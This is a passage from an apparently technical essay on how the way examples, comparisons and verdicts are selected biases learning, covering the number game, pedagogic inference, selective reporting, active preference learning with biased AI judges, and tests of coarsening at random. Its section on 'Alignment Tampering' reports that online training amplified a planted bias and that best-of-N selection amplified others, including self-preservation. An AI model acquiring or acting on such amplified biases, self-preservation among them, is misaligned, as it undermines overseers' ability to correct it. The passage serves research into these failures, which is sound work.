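| Weak sampling | (1/100)³ | (1/100)³ | 1 to 1 |

If the two rules were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the program also accepts 42 is 50% under weak sampling and less than 1% under strong sampling.

Under weak sampling, three multiples of ten in a row are not evidence for "multiples of ten" over "even numbers". Among triples that the program accepts, this one is 125 times as likely if the rule is "multiples of ten". But the program is also 125 times as likely to accept three blindly picked numbers if the rule is "even numbers", so the two factors cancel exactly.

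Strong sampling can happen without anyone trying to be informative. Someone who tries numbers at random and throws away the rejected ones produces the same kind of sample, and so does a developer who keeps only the outputs that pass a check.

A learner may not know which kind of sampling took place. Even if they give strong sampling a probability of only 1%, they should favour "multiples of ten" by about 10 to 1, because under that rule strong sampling makes these three examples a thousand times as likely as weak sampling does.

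The usual loss for a reward model, −log P(verdict | item), in effect assumes weak sampling. It scores only the verdict given the item, so two rules that fit the verdicts equally well get the same score, even if the choice of items is evidence for one of them.

People often do better than this. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum showed eight people randomly drawn examples of a number concept and asked how likely other numbers were to belong to it. After seeing only 60, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they accepted the multiples of ten and rejected nearly everything else, although "multiples of five" and "even numbers" also fitted the examples. A Bayesian model that assumed strong sampling explained 91% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 74% for a version that assumed weak sampling.

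Strong sampling favours the smallest concept that fits the examples, and this preference grows exponentially with the number of examples. Psychologists call this the size principle, and the evidence that people follow it is mixed. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed it more often when he made strong sampling explicit, but not consistently. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, analysed a much larger set of human answers to the number game and found that a model without the size principle fitted slightly better than their baseline model, which includes it.

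### Examples from a teacher

Someone teaching "even numbers" would avoid 20, 50 and 80, since these suggest a narrower rule. A random draw from the even numbers might well include them. Shafto and colleagues describe the teacher and the learner with a pair of formulas, in which h is a concept and d is a set of examples:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) · P(h)

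The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner assumes they were chosen this way. α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0, the teacher chooses at random among the true examples, and as α grows, the teacher comes closer to using only the most helpful ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1.

Each formula depends on the other. One can solve them by starting from an ordinary sampling process and applying them in turn until the probabilities stop changing. There may be several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this procedure reaches.

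Take the two number rules again, equally likely beforehand, and suppose that the learner sees only the number 20.

| Learner's assumption about the chooser | Chance of picking a multiple of ten if the rule is "even numbers" | Odds for "multiples of ten" after seeing 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks any number and reports the result | 10% | 1 to 1 |
| Draws at random from the accepted numbers | 20% | 5 to 1 |
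| Teaches a learner who assumes random draws | 4% | 25 to 1 |
| Teaches a learner who assumes the teacher in the row above | 1% | 105 to 1 |

Each further round multiplies the odds by about four. In the limit, a teacher never uses a multiple of ten to illustrate "even numbers", so a single 20 rules out that concept.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a teacher marks points on a board to show a learner where a hidden rectangle lies. Eighteen students each chose pairs of points for a series of rectangles. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside a rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were in the band closest to its edge. Other students, who were told that a teacher had picked the points, tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, as the model predicts.

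These examples are excellent for finding the rectangle but are a poor sample of the board. A model trained to generate similar examples would produce mostly borderline cases, which may be rare in practice.

### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

In theory, then, a learner should take teaching into account. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the learner is wrong about whether the person is teaching. In their terms, a literal person just pursues a goal, while a pedagogic person acts to show a literal learner what the goal is. A literal robot assumes the person is literal when it infers the goal, and a pedagogic robot assumes the person is pedagogic.

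In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement.

Suppose the grass is allowed half the time and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot then gives a probability of 1/3 that the grass is allowed, and the pedagogic robot gives 0. We can score each robot by the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if the grass is allowed, 0 if not).

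| Person | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

The pedagogic robot performs perfectly with a pedagogic person, but with a literal person it does no better than a robot that ignores the walk and always answers 50%, because it treats every walk on the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden.

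Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs always come in this order, though some may tie, in any game where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Write U(person, robot) for that payoff, with L for literal and P for pedagogic:

U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second follows from the proof's only assumption about people, which is that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person.

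The theorem implies that the literal robot has the better worst case, but it doesn't determine which robot to build for a mixed population. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot has the lower average error if more than 60% of people are teaching.

Milli and Dragan then tested the ordering on demonstrations that 60 people had given in an earlier experiment. The participants moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible sets of rules. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied.

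As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were trying to teach. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, but that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot did better with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

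Part of the explanation is that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model was a better description than the literal model for only 70% of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop alone would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways, which the experiment didn't identify.

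A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve this. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teaching group's moves far better than either model alone, but a robot using the mixture inferred the rules no better. Inference depends only on how much more likely a demonstration is under one goal than under another, so predicting other details of behaviour more accurately doesn't improve it. For example, a model could be badly wrong about how fast people walk and still be right about what it means when they step on the grass.

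Milli and Dragan's formal example of this is less convincing because it depends on the robot treating two goals as equally likely when one is twice as common in the data. If the robot used the true frequencies, the model with the better predictions would also give the better inferences.

The game shows that a pedagogic model can fit people well by the usual standards and still fail to beat a literal one. But it is only one small game, and the most surprising difference wasn't significant, so it can't show that learners should always ignore teaching.

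### Choosers who want to persuade

A helpful teacher makes even a literal learner better off, but someone who wants the learner to reach a particular conclusion, true or not, can make them worse off without saying anything false. The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

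Each head the learner observes directly doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. How much the report should change those odds depends on the reporter's rule for choosing flips. A follow-up essay, *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out the first and last rows of this table. The middle row adds a reporter who argues for heads but can report only three flips.

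| Reporter's rule | Odds that the coin favours heads | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reports three flips picked in advance, whatever they show | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Reports any three heads, if there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
| Reports every head and no tails | 1 to 16 | 6% |

In the last row, the learner can infer that the other seven flips were tails because they weren't reported, which gives 2³/2⁷ = 1/16. In the middle row, the learner finds out only that there were at least three heads. A coin that favours heads gives at least three 99.7% of the time, and one that favours tails does so 70% of the time, so the report is weak evidence.

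The learner may know only part of the rule. Suppose they think the reporter is equally likely to have picked three flips at random in advance or to be reporting every head. They then have to calculate how probable this exact report is under each combination of rule and coin. The resulting posterior probability is 51%, so they learn almost nothing about the coin from the report.

If the learner knows only that the reporter is truthful and sees the flips but not which coin it is, the probability that the coin favours heads could be anywhere from 6% to 99.9%. It is 6% if the reporter makes this report only when the other seven flips are tails, and 99.9% if the reporter makes it only when all ten are heads. If the reporter also knows which coin it is, these limits no longer hold, because the reporter might make this report only when the coin favours tails.

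As with the rating log, more reports don't help a learner who is wrong about how the reports were selected. *Heads I Win, Tails?* describes a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. In 10,000 flips it produces about 100 tails, and a reporter who lists only those can persuade a trusting learner that the coin strongly favours tails. More reporters help if just one of them is selective, since that person's reports will differ from everyone else's. They help much less if all the reporters have the same incentive to leave things out, as when a group punishes members who mention inconvenient facts.

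The essay's partial remedy is to disclose the rule for choosing examples. A learner who knows that someone reports every head and no tails can reconstruct all ten flips.

Courts use a different remedy, hearing from two people with opposite aims. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes this as almost as good as one impartial investigator when there are only two possible answers. That is right if both sides can report everything that helps them, but a limit on what they report can make the exchange uninformative. Suppose each side may name at most three flips, and they name three heads and three tails. The learner then knows only that there were between three and seven heads, which is equally likely with either coin. The learner can tell the coins apart only when one side has fewer than three flips to name. If the advocate for tails can find only two, there were eight heads, and the odds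 are 64 to 1 in favour of the coin that favours heads.

Selective evidence is still evidence, and the same essay warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the best evidence for their own side has no reason to assume that an opponent who says something true is hiding more such evidence.

### Choosing the kind of feedback

People often choose how to give feedback as well as what to give it on. A user who gets a bad answer might click thumbs-down, rewrite the answer, or close the window. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan argued in 2020 that the form of feedback a person chooses is itself evidence of what they want.

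Suppose that 500 of 1,000 bad answers contain a small slip and the other 500 are useless. Users rewrite 30% of the answers with a slip and give 10% of them a thumbs-down. They rewrite 5% of the useless answers and give 40% of them a thumbs-down. Of the 175 rewritten answers, 86% contain only a slip. Of the 250 answers with a thumbs-down, 200 are useless, so the probability that such an answer is useless is 80%. Naive conditioning leaves this probability at 50%, because it treats a thumbs-down as evidence only that the answer is bad, which is true of both kinds.

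To use this evidence, the developer has to know which options each user had. If the phone app doesn't let users rewrite an answer, and everyone who would have rewritten one clicks thumbs-down instead, only 53% of thumbs-downs from phones are for useless answers. A developer who applied the 80% figure to these thumbs-downs would make the pedagogic robot's mistake of inferring a deliberate choice from behaviour that has another cause.

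### Language models and chosen examples

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, so it matters whether they consider how someone chose the examples. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave the number game to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. They told the models that a computer program had produced certain numbers and asked whether it would also produce others. As people see more examples, they increasingly favour the smallest concept that fits, but the models mostly didn't. Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people.

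The models did better when the prompt listed the properties of each number, such as being even or a power of two. GPT-4o's answers then closely matched people's. Its knowledge of these properties was already almost perfect, so Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that it didn't consider the relevant concepts without help.

o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, had the opposite problem in Bazigaran and Sohn's experiment. After a single example, it rarely accepted any other number. Its answers fitted best with a learner that always adopts the concept under which the examples are most probable. The narrowest range that contains 15 is 15 alone, so such a learner has no reason to accept anything else. This is the size principle without any prior expectation that a concept will cover more than one number.

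Neither experiment shows whether a model takes the sampling process into account, because neither varied it. A direct test would present 20, 50 and 80 to the same model, sometimes as random draws from the accepted numbers, sometimes as a teacher's choice and sometimes as blind guesses that turned out to be right. If the model takes the process into account, its answer about 42 should change with the description.

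These models are also old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models released up to April 2026 with people on 258 psychology experiments. Newer and larger models resembled people more. On text experiments, the best model's answers explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants explained 93% of the variation in the other half's. The comparison covers many kinds of reasoning, and resembling people isn't the same as reasoning correctly about samples.

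*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested more closely whether models adapt to a speaker, using incomplete instructions instead of examples. When the speaker relied on context to fill the gaps, three models chose the contextually plausible reading in 89–98% of cases. When the speaker meant everything literally, the GPT model still chose that reading in 79% of cases, the Gemini model in 70% and the Claude model in 92%, even after feedback suggesting that it was probably wrong. The models mostly kept reading intentions into the literal speaker's words, as the pedagogic robot does with a literal person's walk.

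Models can also teach. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026), each model watched a simulated learner take a route through a network and could reveal one connection to help it find a better route. Most models' choices best matched those of an ideal teacher who infers which connections the learner doesn't know about. If developers use such a model to write training examples for another, it may select examples based on what the second model lacks, and a training loss that assumes weak sampling can't use the information in that selection.

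## Comparisons chosen or produced by the model in training

A teacher who chooses examples knows the answer, but a model in training doesn't, so it can only use the verdicts it already has to choose which comparisons raters should judge next. This makes how it chooses easier to ignore than how a teacher or a user does. But the model may also write the answers being compared, in which case raters may never see some comparisons that would reveal a fault.

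### Choosing from past verdicts

Suppose a learner picks an item x₁, receives the verdict y₁, uses it to pick x₂, and so on. The probability of the whole record is a product over the steps:

P(record | θ, φ) = ∏ P(xₜ | earlier items and verdicts, φ) · P(yₜ | xₜ, θ).

The first factor in each step is the probability of the learner's choice. It depends on the recorded data and the selection rule φ but not on θ, so it doesn't affect which θ fits best. The remaining factors give the same likelihood as if the items had been fixed in advance. The verdicts that the learner never asked for are missing at random (MAR), however it used the recorded data to choose its questions. Chipeta and Diggle (2015), in *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman*, give a two-stage version of this argument for geographical surveys and relate it to Rubin's result. Their proof also requires that the first batch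 not depend on the unknown quantity. A learner that starts from self-selected user ratings therefore inherits their bias.

In *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation*, Kristensen and Parner (2025) prove the general result for clinical trials that change course as data arrive. They contrast such trials with a study that collects all its data and then discards everything collected after the running average peaked.

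Suppose each rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability p. One developer asks a second rater only if the first prefers B. Another always asks two raters, but deletes the second verdict if the first rater prefers A and the second prefers B.

| Record | A's share | Probability if the developer stops early | Probability if the developer deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | p | p(1 − p) |
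| A, A | 100% | | p² |
| B, A | 50% | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) |
| B, B | 0% | (1 − p)² | (1 − p)² |

If p is 1/2, A's share averages 62.5% under both rules, so both bias the average. But when the developer stops early, an analyst who ignores the rule still gives every record the correct probability. If all values of p were equally likely beforehand, a single A correctly raises the expected p from 1/2 to 2/3. When the developer deletes, a single A always means that a B was deleted, so the expected p should stay at 1/2.

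Kristensen and Parner warn that the Bayesian argument also requires distinctness, meaning that the stopping threshold and the true effect are independent in the prior. If they are related, the posterior mean needs a correction that closely resembles the usual correction for bias.

### Averages over chosen items

In active learning, the learner chooses which items people label. It is usually trained to minimise the average loss over the labelled items. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that this average is a biased estimate of the loss over the whole population, because the learner tends to choose difficult items.

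Suppose a reward model picks the wrong answer in 10% of 90,000 ordinary pairs and 50% of 10,000 hard ones, for an overall error rate of 14%. The learner has 100 pairs labelled, half of them hard. The labels will reveal about 5 errors among the 50 ordinary pairs and 25 among the 50 hard ones, for an error rate of 30%.

The developer knows the probability of each choice and can correct for it. Let N be the number of items in the pool, M the number labelled, and q the probability with which the learner picked its m-th item from those remaining. Farquhar and colleagues multiply that item's loss by

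v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1).

If the learner picks uniformly at random, or labels the whole pool, every weight is 1. If it labels only a small part of the pool, an item's weight is close to its chance of being picked under uniform sampling, divided by its actual chance. In the example, this gives 1.8 for ordinary pairs and 0.2 for hard ones, and the estimate becomes (5 × 1.8 + 25 × 0.2)/100 = 14%. The correction requires that every remaining item have some chance of being picked. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring item doesn't meet this condition, but it can if it sometimes picks at random instead.

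Removing the bias improved a linear regression but slightly harmed neural networks that classified images of handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues explain that overfitting makes a flexible network's training loss too low, while choosing hard items makes it too high. The two errors partly cancelled, and the correction removed only the second. The correction usually helps when a developer uses chosen items to evaluate a finished model, because there is no such overfitting to offset.

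### When the model is wrong

David MacKay noted the bias in 1992 but, according to Farquhar and colleagues, dismissed it because a Bayesian needs only the likelihood. This argument assumes that the model can represent the truth. In *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, MacKay acknowledged that all his criteria for choosing data rely on this assumption, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

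An active learner uses its model both to choose data and to fit them. Suppose short, medium and long answers should score 0, 1 and 0, but the learner's model is a straight line relating score to length. Scores for the shortest and longest answers give the best estimate of the line's slope, so the learner requests only those. Both scores are accurately given as 0, and the fitted line then predicts 0 for every answer, including medium ones.

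Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, divide the resulting error into parts. Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best function that the model can represent, and f̂ the function it learns. The mean squared error on the test distribution is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)].

If the three lengths are equally common, the best line is flat at 1/3. The first term is then 0.22, the second is 0.11 and the third is zero, so the learner's choice of questions raised the error from 0.22 to 0.33. In nonlinear models the third term can be negative, when the chosen data push the model in the opposite direction from its built-in error. Tang and colleagues propose a rule that favors such data, as well as informative and representative data. In their experiments, it did better than rules without the extra term.

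### Judges whose errors no longer cancel

Developers often use AI judges to label comparisons because human labels cost more. Suppose people have no preference between long and short answers, but an AI judge picks the long answer 60% of the time in coding and 40% in conversation. On an even mix, the judge picks the long answer half the time, and a reward model that fits a single length effect across both domains correctly learns no preference. If active selection takes 80% of its comparisons from coding, the judge picks the long answer 56% of the time, and the reward model learns to favour length.

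Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, express this as an equation. Let X be the difference in features between two answers, δ the judge's probability of preferring the first answer minus people's, and ω how much more often the learner selects a comparison than it occurs in the reference data. Then

E[δX] among selected comparisons = E[δX] in the reference data + E[(ω − 1)δX] in the reference data.

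The first term on the right can be zero when the second is not, so checking the judge on the reference data doesn't show that it will be unbiased on the selected comparisons.

The proposed remedy, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), models the judge's log-odds as the difference in human reward plus a deviation specific to that judge. It selects comparisons that help separate the two. When the reward and the deviation each have one unknown, the useful information about the human reward is A − C²/D, where A is the apparent information about the reward, D is the information about the deviation, and C measures how similarly the two affect the labels. If A and D are both 1 and C is 0.9, the useful information is only 0.19. NAOD also prioritizes the parts of the reward that most affect the trained policy.

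Du and colleagues tested it on archived data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They used 17 judges, up to 512 new human labels and up to 1,024 judge labels, and fitted the same joint model after applying each selection rule. They measured regret, the loss from using the learned policy instead of the best one, against a reward fitted to separate human data.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy in predicting people's choices |
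|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain outcomes (entropy) | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Least overall uncertainty about parameters (D-optimal) | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Like NAOD, but ignoring the loss of information | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD had 29% lower regret than the matched rule in the fourth row, and lower regret in 14 of 15 random splits of the data. It improved accuracy very little, so the case for NAOD depends on whether this measure of regret reflects what matters in a deployed model. The rewards also had only two dimensions per judge, far fewer than a real reward model would use.

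NAOD must learn from earlier data how the judge deviates from people. In a simulation, it did worse than the matched rule when it had too little of this data, about as well when the earlier sample was as large as the current one, and better when the earlier sample was twice as large.

### Does choosing comparisons beat chance?

Random selection avoids most of these problems, so a developer needs a good reason to give it up. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with active selection in online direct preference optimisation, where a model repeatedly generates answers and trains on verdicts about them. The active method chose the prompts with the most varied answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in estimated reward. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several AI judges, the trained model's answers did not beat the original's consistently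 more often than with random selection. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs.

The exception was Gemma-2B, trained for harmlessness. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points (with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs) under random selection with one of the judges, but hardly changed under active selection. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection may prevent occasional collapses in fragile models. Two stronger base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, showed much smaller differences.

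Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that active selection does help, but their methods choose almost the opposite pairs. If the learner's confidence interval for a reward gap runs from 1 to 5, it's already clear which answer is better. If the interval runs from −0.3 to 0.7, the estimate is more precise, but either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun therefore request labels for near-ties, the comparisons that the margin filters described earlier would remove. Their methods consistently outperformed existing ones at predicting preferences and at picking the best of several answers. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, so their negative result doesn't rule out these gains.

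Zhao and Jun's guarantee on the number of labels assumes that the preference model is correct and that the labels come from the people whose preferences it describes. This matters when people are almost indifferent between two options, because a small bias in a judge can then decide the comparison. That may be why choosing the most uncertain outcomes did so badly with Du and colleagues' biased judges.

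The largest reported gain comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), which used estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which answers to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the performance of ordinary offline training with 200,000. But it also kept updating the model that wrote the answers, while the offline method compared only answers from the original model, so the tenfold gain isn't due to selection alone. The labels came from a simulator that follows the same Bradley–Terry formula as the reward model. Human raters may not follow it, and this kind of mismatch makes active selection risky.

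### When the better answers carry a bias

In online training, the model supplies both the answers and the data on which the next choice is based. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, show how this can strengthen a bias that raters don't share. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer when a prompt contained "can you": good answers that kept mentioning "AI", and unhelpful or harmful answers that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers kept the best and worst answers to each prompt as a training pair.

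The word appeared only in the winning answer in 41.2% of the pairs and only in the losing answer in 0.12%, or about six pairs. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. Neither result shows that the raters liked the word. When Hahm and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs that differed only in whether they included the word, it preferred the answer without the word 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings preferred the answer with the word in 77% of such pairs.

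The data contain few comparisons involving good answers without the word, which is a failure of overlap. Suppose an answer's reward is a if it is good, plus b if it contains the word, and the raters' true values are a = 2 and b = 0. If every good answer contains the word and no bad one does, the verdict between a good answer and a bad one depends only on a + b, so a = 1 and b = 1 fit the verdicts just as well as the true values. A reward model that learns a = 1 and b = 1 will prefer the answer with the word when two answers are equally good. With β = 0.5, this preference multiplies the odds in that answer's favour by about 7. Keeping only the best and worst of four answers probably makes the problem worse, because two good answers then rarely form a pair.

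The table shows how often answers contained the word before and after optimisation. "Best of 16" means generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, trained by reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation | 19% | 100% |
| Biased model, best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Model whose biased answers are only slightly better, best of 16 | 11% | 33% |
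| Ordinary Qwen3-4B, trained on the biased reward | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the biased reward | 11% | 15% |

When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the bias didn't grow. Picking the best of 16 answers also amplified nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and self-preservation.

Two mechanisms contribute to these results. The first is the faulty reward model. The last two rows isolate its effect, which is real but much smaller, since the ordinary models had no link between quality and the word. The second mechanism is selection for quality, which doesn't require a faulty reward model. If nearly all of a model's good answers contain the word, choosing good answers also selects for the word, as in rejection sampling. Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-N test with four outside reward models that preferred answers without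 the word when all else was equal, and the bias still increased.

The rise to 100% also reflects an extreme setup. The researchers made the answers that lacked the word deliberately bad, and in reinforcement learning they set β to 0.001, which does almost nothing to keep the policy near its starting point. They leave open whether ordinary training creates such a strong link between quality and a bias. However, adding just 5% of pairs with this link to ordinary preference data was enough for the bias to grow under best-of-N selection.

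### Attempted remedies

Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist misleading features. With WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, the bias reached 100%, while the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 90% of the time. InfoRM, which tries to filter out irrelevant information, and RRM, which adds artificial comparisons, limited the bias to 59% and 67% respectively. But the models trained with them improved much less in quality, and their answers beat the original's only 64% and 70% of the time. None of the three reward models stopped the bias from growing under best-of-N selection.

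They also repeated the whole process, each time adding comparisons between answers from the latest trained model and fitting a new reward model. The bias grew almost as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, but far more slowly in the fifth. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained the word. In the example, such pairs give a alone, and subtracting a from a + b gives b. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

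A more direct remedy would be to add good answers without the word, written by people or by another model, and have raters compare them with good answers that contain it. None of the tested remedies did this. This remedy requires knowing which bias to look for, and the researchers' detector is not yet reliable enough to identify it. The detector checks whether a model's answers to a prompt form two separate clusters with different rewards. It flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one, and the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you". But it had a false positive rate of 56% when used to test whether a particular prompt triggers the bias.

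## What can be tested about a selection mechanism

Before correcting for selection, a developer needs to know whether it has biased the data. The selected data usually can't reveal this, because almost any log is consistent with some mechanism that satisfies coarsening at random (CAR). A test needs outside information, such as verdicts on unselected items.

### Why the log alone can't refute CAR

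Gill and colleagues proved in 1997 that CAR puts no restriction on the distribution of reports if there are finitely many possible states, a result they summarize as "CAR is everything". Whatever mix of reports an analyst sees, some distribution of states and some protocol satisfying CAR would produce exactly that mix.

Jaeger recovers the result by looking at an analyst who ignores selection. Let m(U) be the share of the log that consists of report U. The analyst chooses the probabilities of the states to maximise the average of log P(U true) over the log. Raising the probability of a state w increases this average at the rate

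Σ m(U) / P(U true), summed over the reports U that are true in w.

At the maximum, this rate is the same for every state with positive probability. Otherwise the analyst could improve the fit by moving probability from one state to another. If we weight the rates by the states' probabilities and add them up, each P(U true) cancels and leaves the sum of all the m(U), which is 1. So the rate is 1 in each of these states.

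Suppose the judge makes report U with probability m(U)/P(U true) whenever U is true. In each possible state, the probabilities of the true reports add up to 1, so they form a proper protocol. The probability of reporting U is the same in every state where U is true, so the protocol satisfies CAR. Report U then appears with probability P(U true) · m(U)/P(U true) = m(U), as in the log.

For the thousand answers, this construction gives the alternative from the first section, in which 29% of answers are good and users rate good and bad ones equally often. CAR fits perfectly, although the true selection ratio is 0.1. Robins (2015) states the same result for missing data in general, provided every item has some chance of being fully observed.

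An analyst therefore cannot refute CAR with any log of this kind, but assuming it determines the analyst's conclusion, which here is 29% instead of 80%.

### When extra knowledge can refute it

The theorem does not contradict the earlier finding that CAR is impossible for the reviewer who only gives reassurance. Jaeger explains that the impossibility results take as given which states and reports can occur, whereas the theorem leaves both open.

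Suppose half of the reviewer's reports are "not false" and half are "not rude". CAR fits this log if every response is neither false nor rude and the reviewer flips a coin to choose which to report. If a response were false, the reviewer would then report "not rude" half the time and "false" the other half. An analyst who knows that some responses are false, and that the reviewer never reports a fault, can reject this explanation.

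Even where CAR can hold, the frequencies of the reports can also refute it. For the reviewer who can say "not false", "not rude" or "not fine", CAR requires a fair coin flip between the two true reports, so "not false" can't make up more than half of the log. If it makes up 60% and the other two reports 20% each, an analyst who knows that all three kinds of response occur, and that these are the only possible reports, can reject CAR. Without that knowledge, CAR could still hold, because half of the responses could be fine and half rude, with the reviewer saying "not false" 60% of the time for both kinds.

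Assumptions about the judgements themselves can have the same effect. An abstract example from Jaeger can be applied to two reviewers who are assumed to agree equally often whether or not the first one approves. Of 13 records, six show only that the first reviewer approved, three only that the second approved, three only that the second disapproved, and one that both disapproved. In the best fit that ignores selection, the first reviewer approves 85% of answers and the two agree on 64%. But for answers that the first reviewer approved and the second disapproved, the formula above then gives report probabilities that add up to 1.11. No protocol can have probabilities that total more than 1, so a statistical test on a large log with these proportions would reject strong CAR.

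Weak CAR, which ignores states with probability zero, still fits if the reviewers never disagree. An analyst who knows from another source that they sometimes disagree can reject weak CAR too.

Such a test rejects only the combination of CAR and the assumed model. CAR may still be true if the reviewers agree more often on good answers than on bad ones. Ratings that don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula may also reflect either selection or raters whose preferences never followed the formula. A good fit doesn't rule out selection, because a selection ratio that grows steadily with length fits the formula perfectly.

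Cator (2004), in *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption*, found a case where a much safer assumption is enough to test CAR. Each patient visits a doctor once, and the doctor records whether a disease has begun. A chatbot could collect similar data by asking each user once, at some point in a long conversation, whether anything has gone wrong so far. CAR would then mean that the timing of the question is unrelated to when things go wrong.

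Suppose the app asks 500 users in the first half of the conversation whether something has gone wrong, and 400 say yes. It asks another 500 in the second half, and 100 say yes. Once something has gone wrong, the true answer stays yes, so under CAR the share of users saying yes couldn't fall from 80% to 20%. The app must be asking users sooner when they have had trouble.

The opposite bias could escape notice. If the app waited longer to ask users who had trouble, the share of yeses would rise over time, which CAR also allows. Cator concludes that data can sometimes reject CAR but can never verify it. The theorem doesn't cover the app because it applies only if every possible set of states is available as a report, and the app's only reports are "before this moment" and "after it".

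### Tests of stronger conditions

Some tests for missing data check conditions stricter than the one that makes selection ignorable, such as that data are missing completely at random (MCAR). Suppose two reviewers judge the same answers and each sometimes leaves no verdict. If verdicts are MCAR, the second reviewer's verdict must be missing equally often whether the first approved or disapproved, and a developer can check this. But *Optimal nonparametric testing of Missing Completely At Random* (2022) identifies departures from MCAR that no test can detect better than chance.

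*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) applies similar checks to a version of missing at random (MAR) in which missingness may depend only on variables that are never missing. With two or more partly missing variables, a test can refute this version but not verify it. Rubin's condition, which lets missingness depend on anything the analyst has observed, remains untestable. If a developer sends experts mostly the answers that a first reviewer disliked, and some of the first reviewer's verdicts are also missing, the data could fail the test of the stricter version and still meet Rubin's condition.

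*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) presents tests for some models in which verdicts are missing not at random (MNAR). In the broadest of these, whether a value is missing can depend on any other missing value, but not on its own value. This model therefore excludes the most common worry about user ratings, that people stay silent because they are satisfied.

### Auditing a random sample

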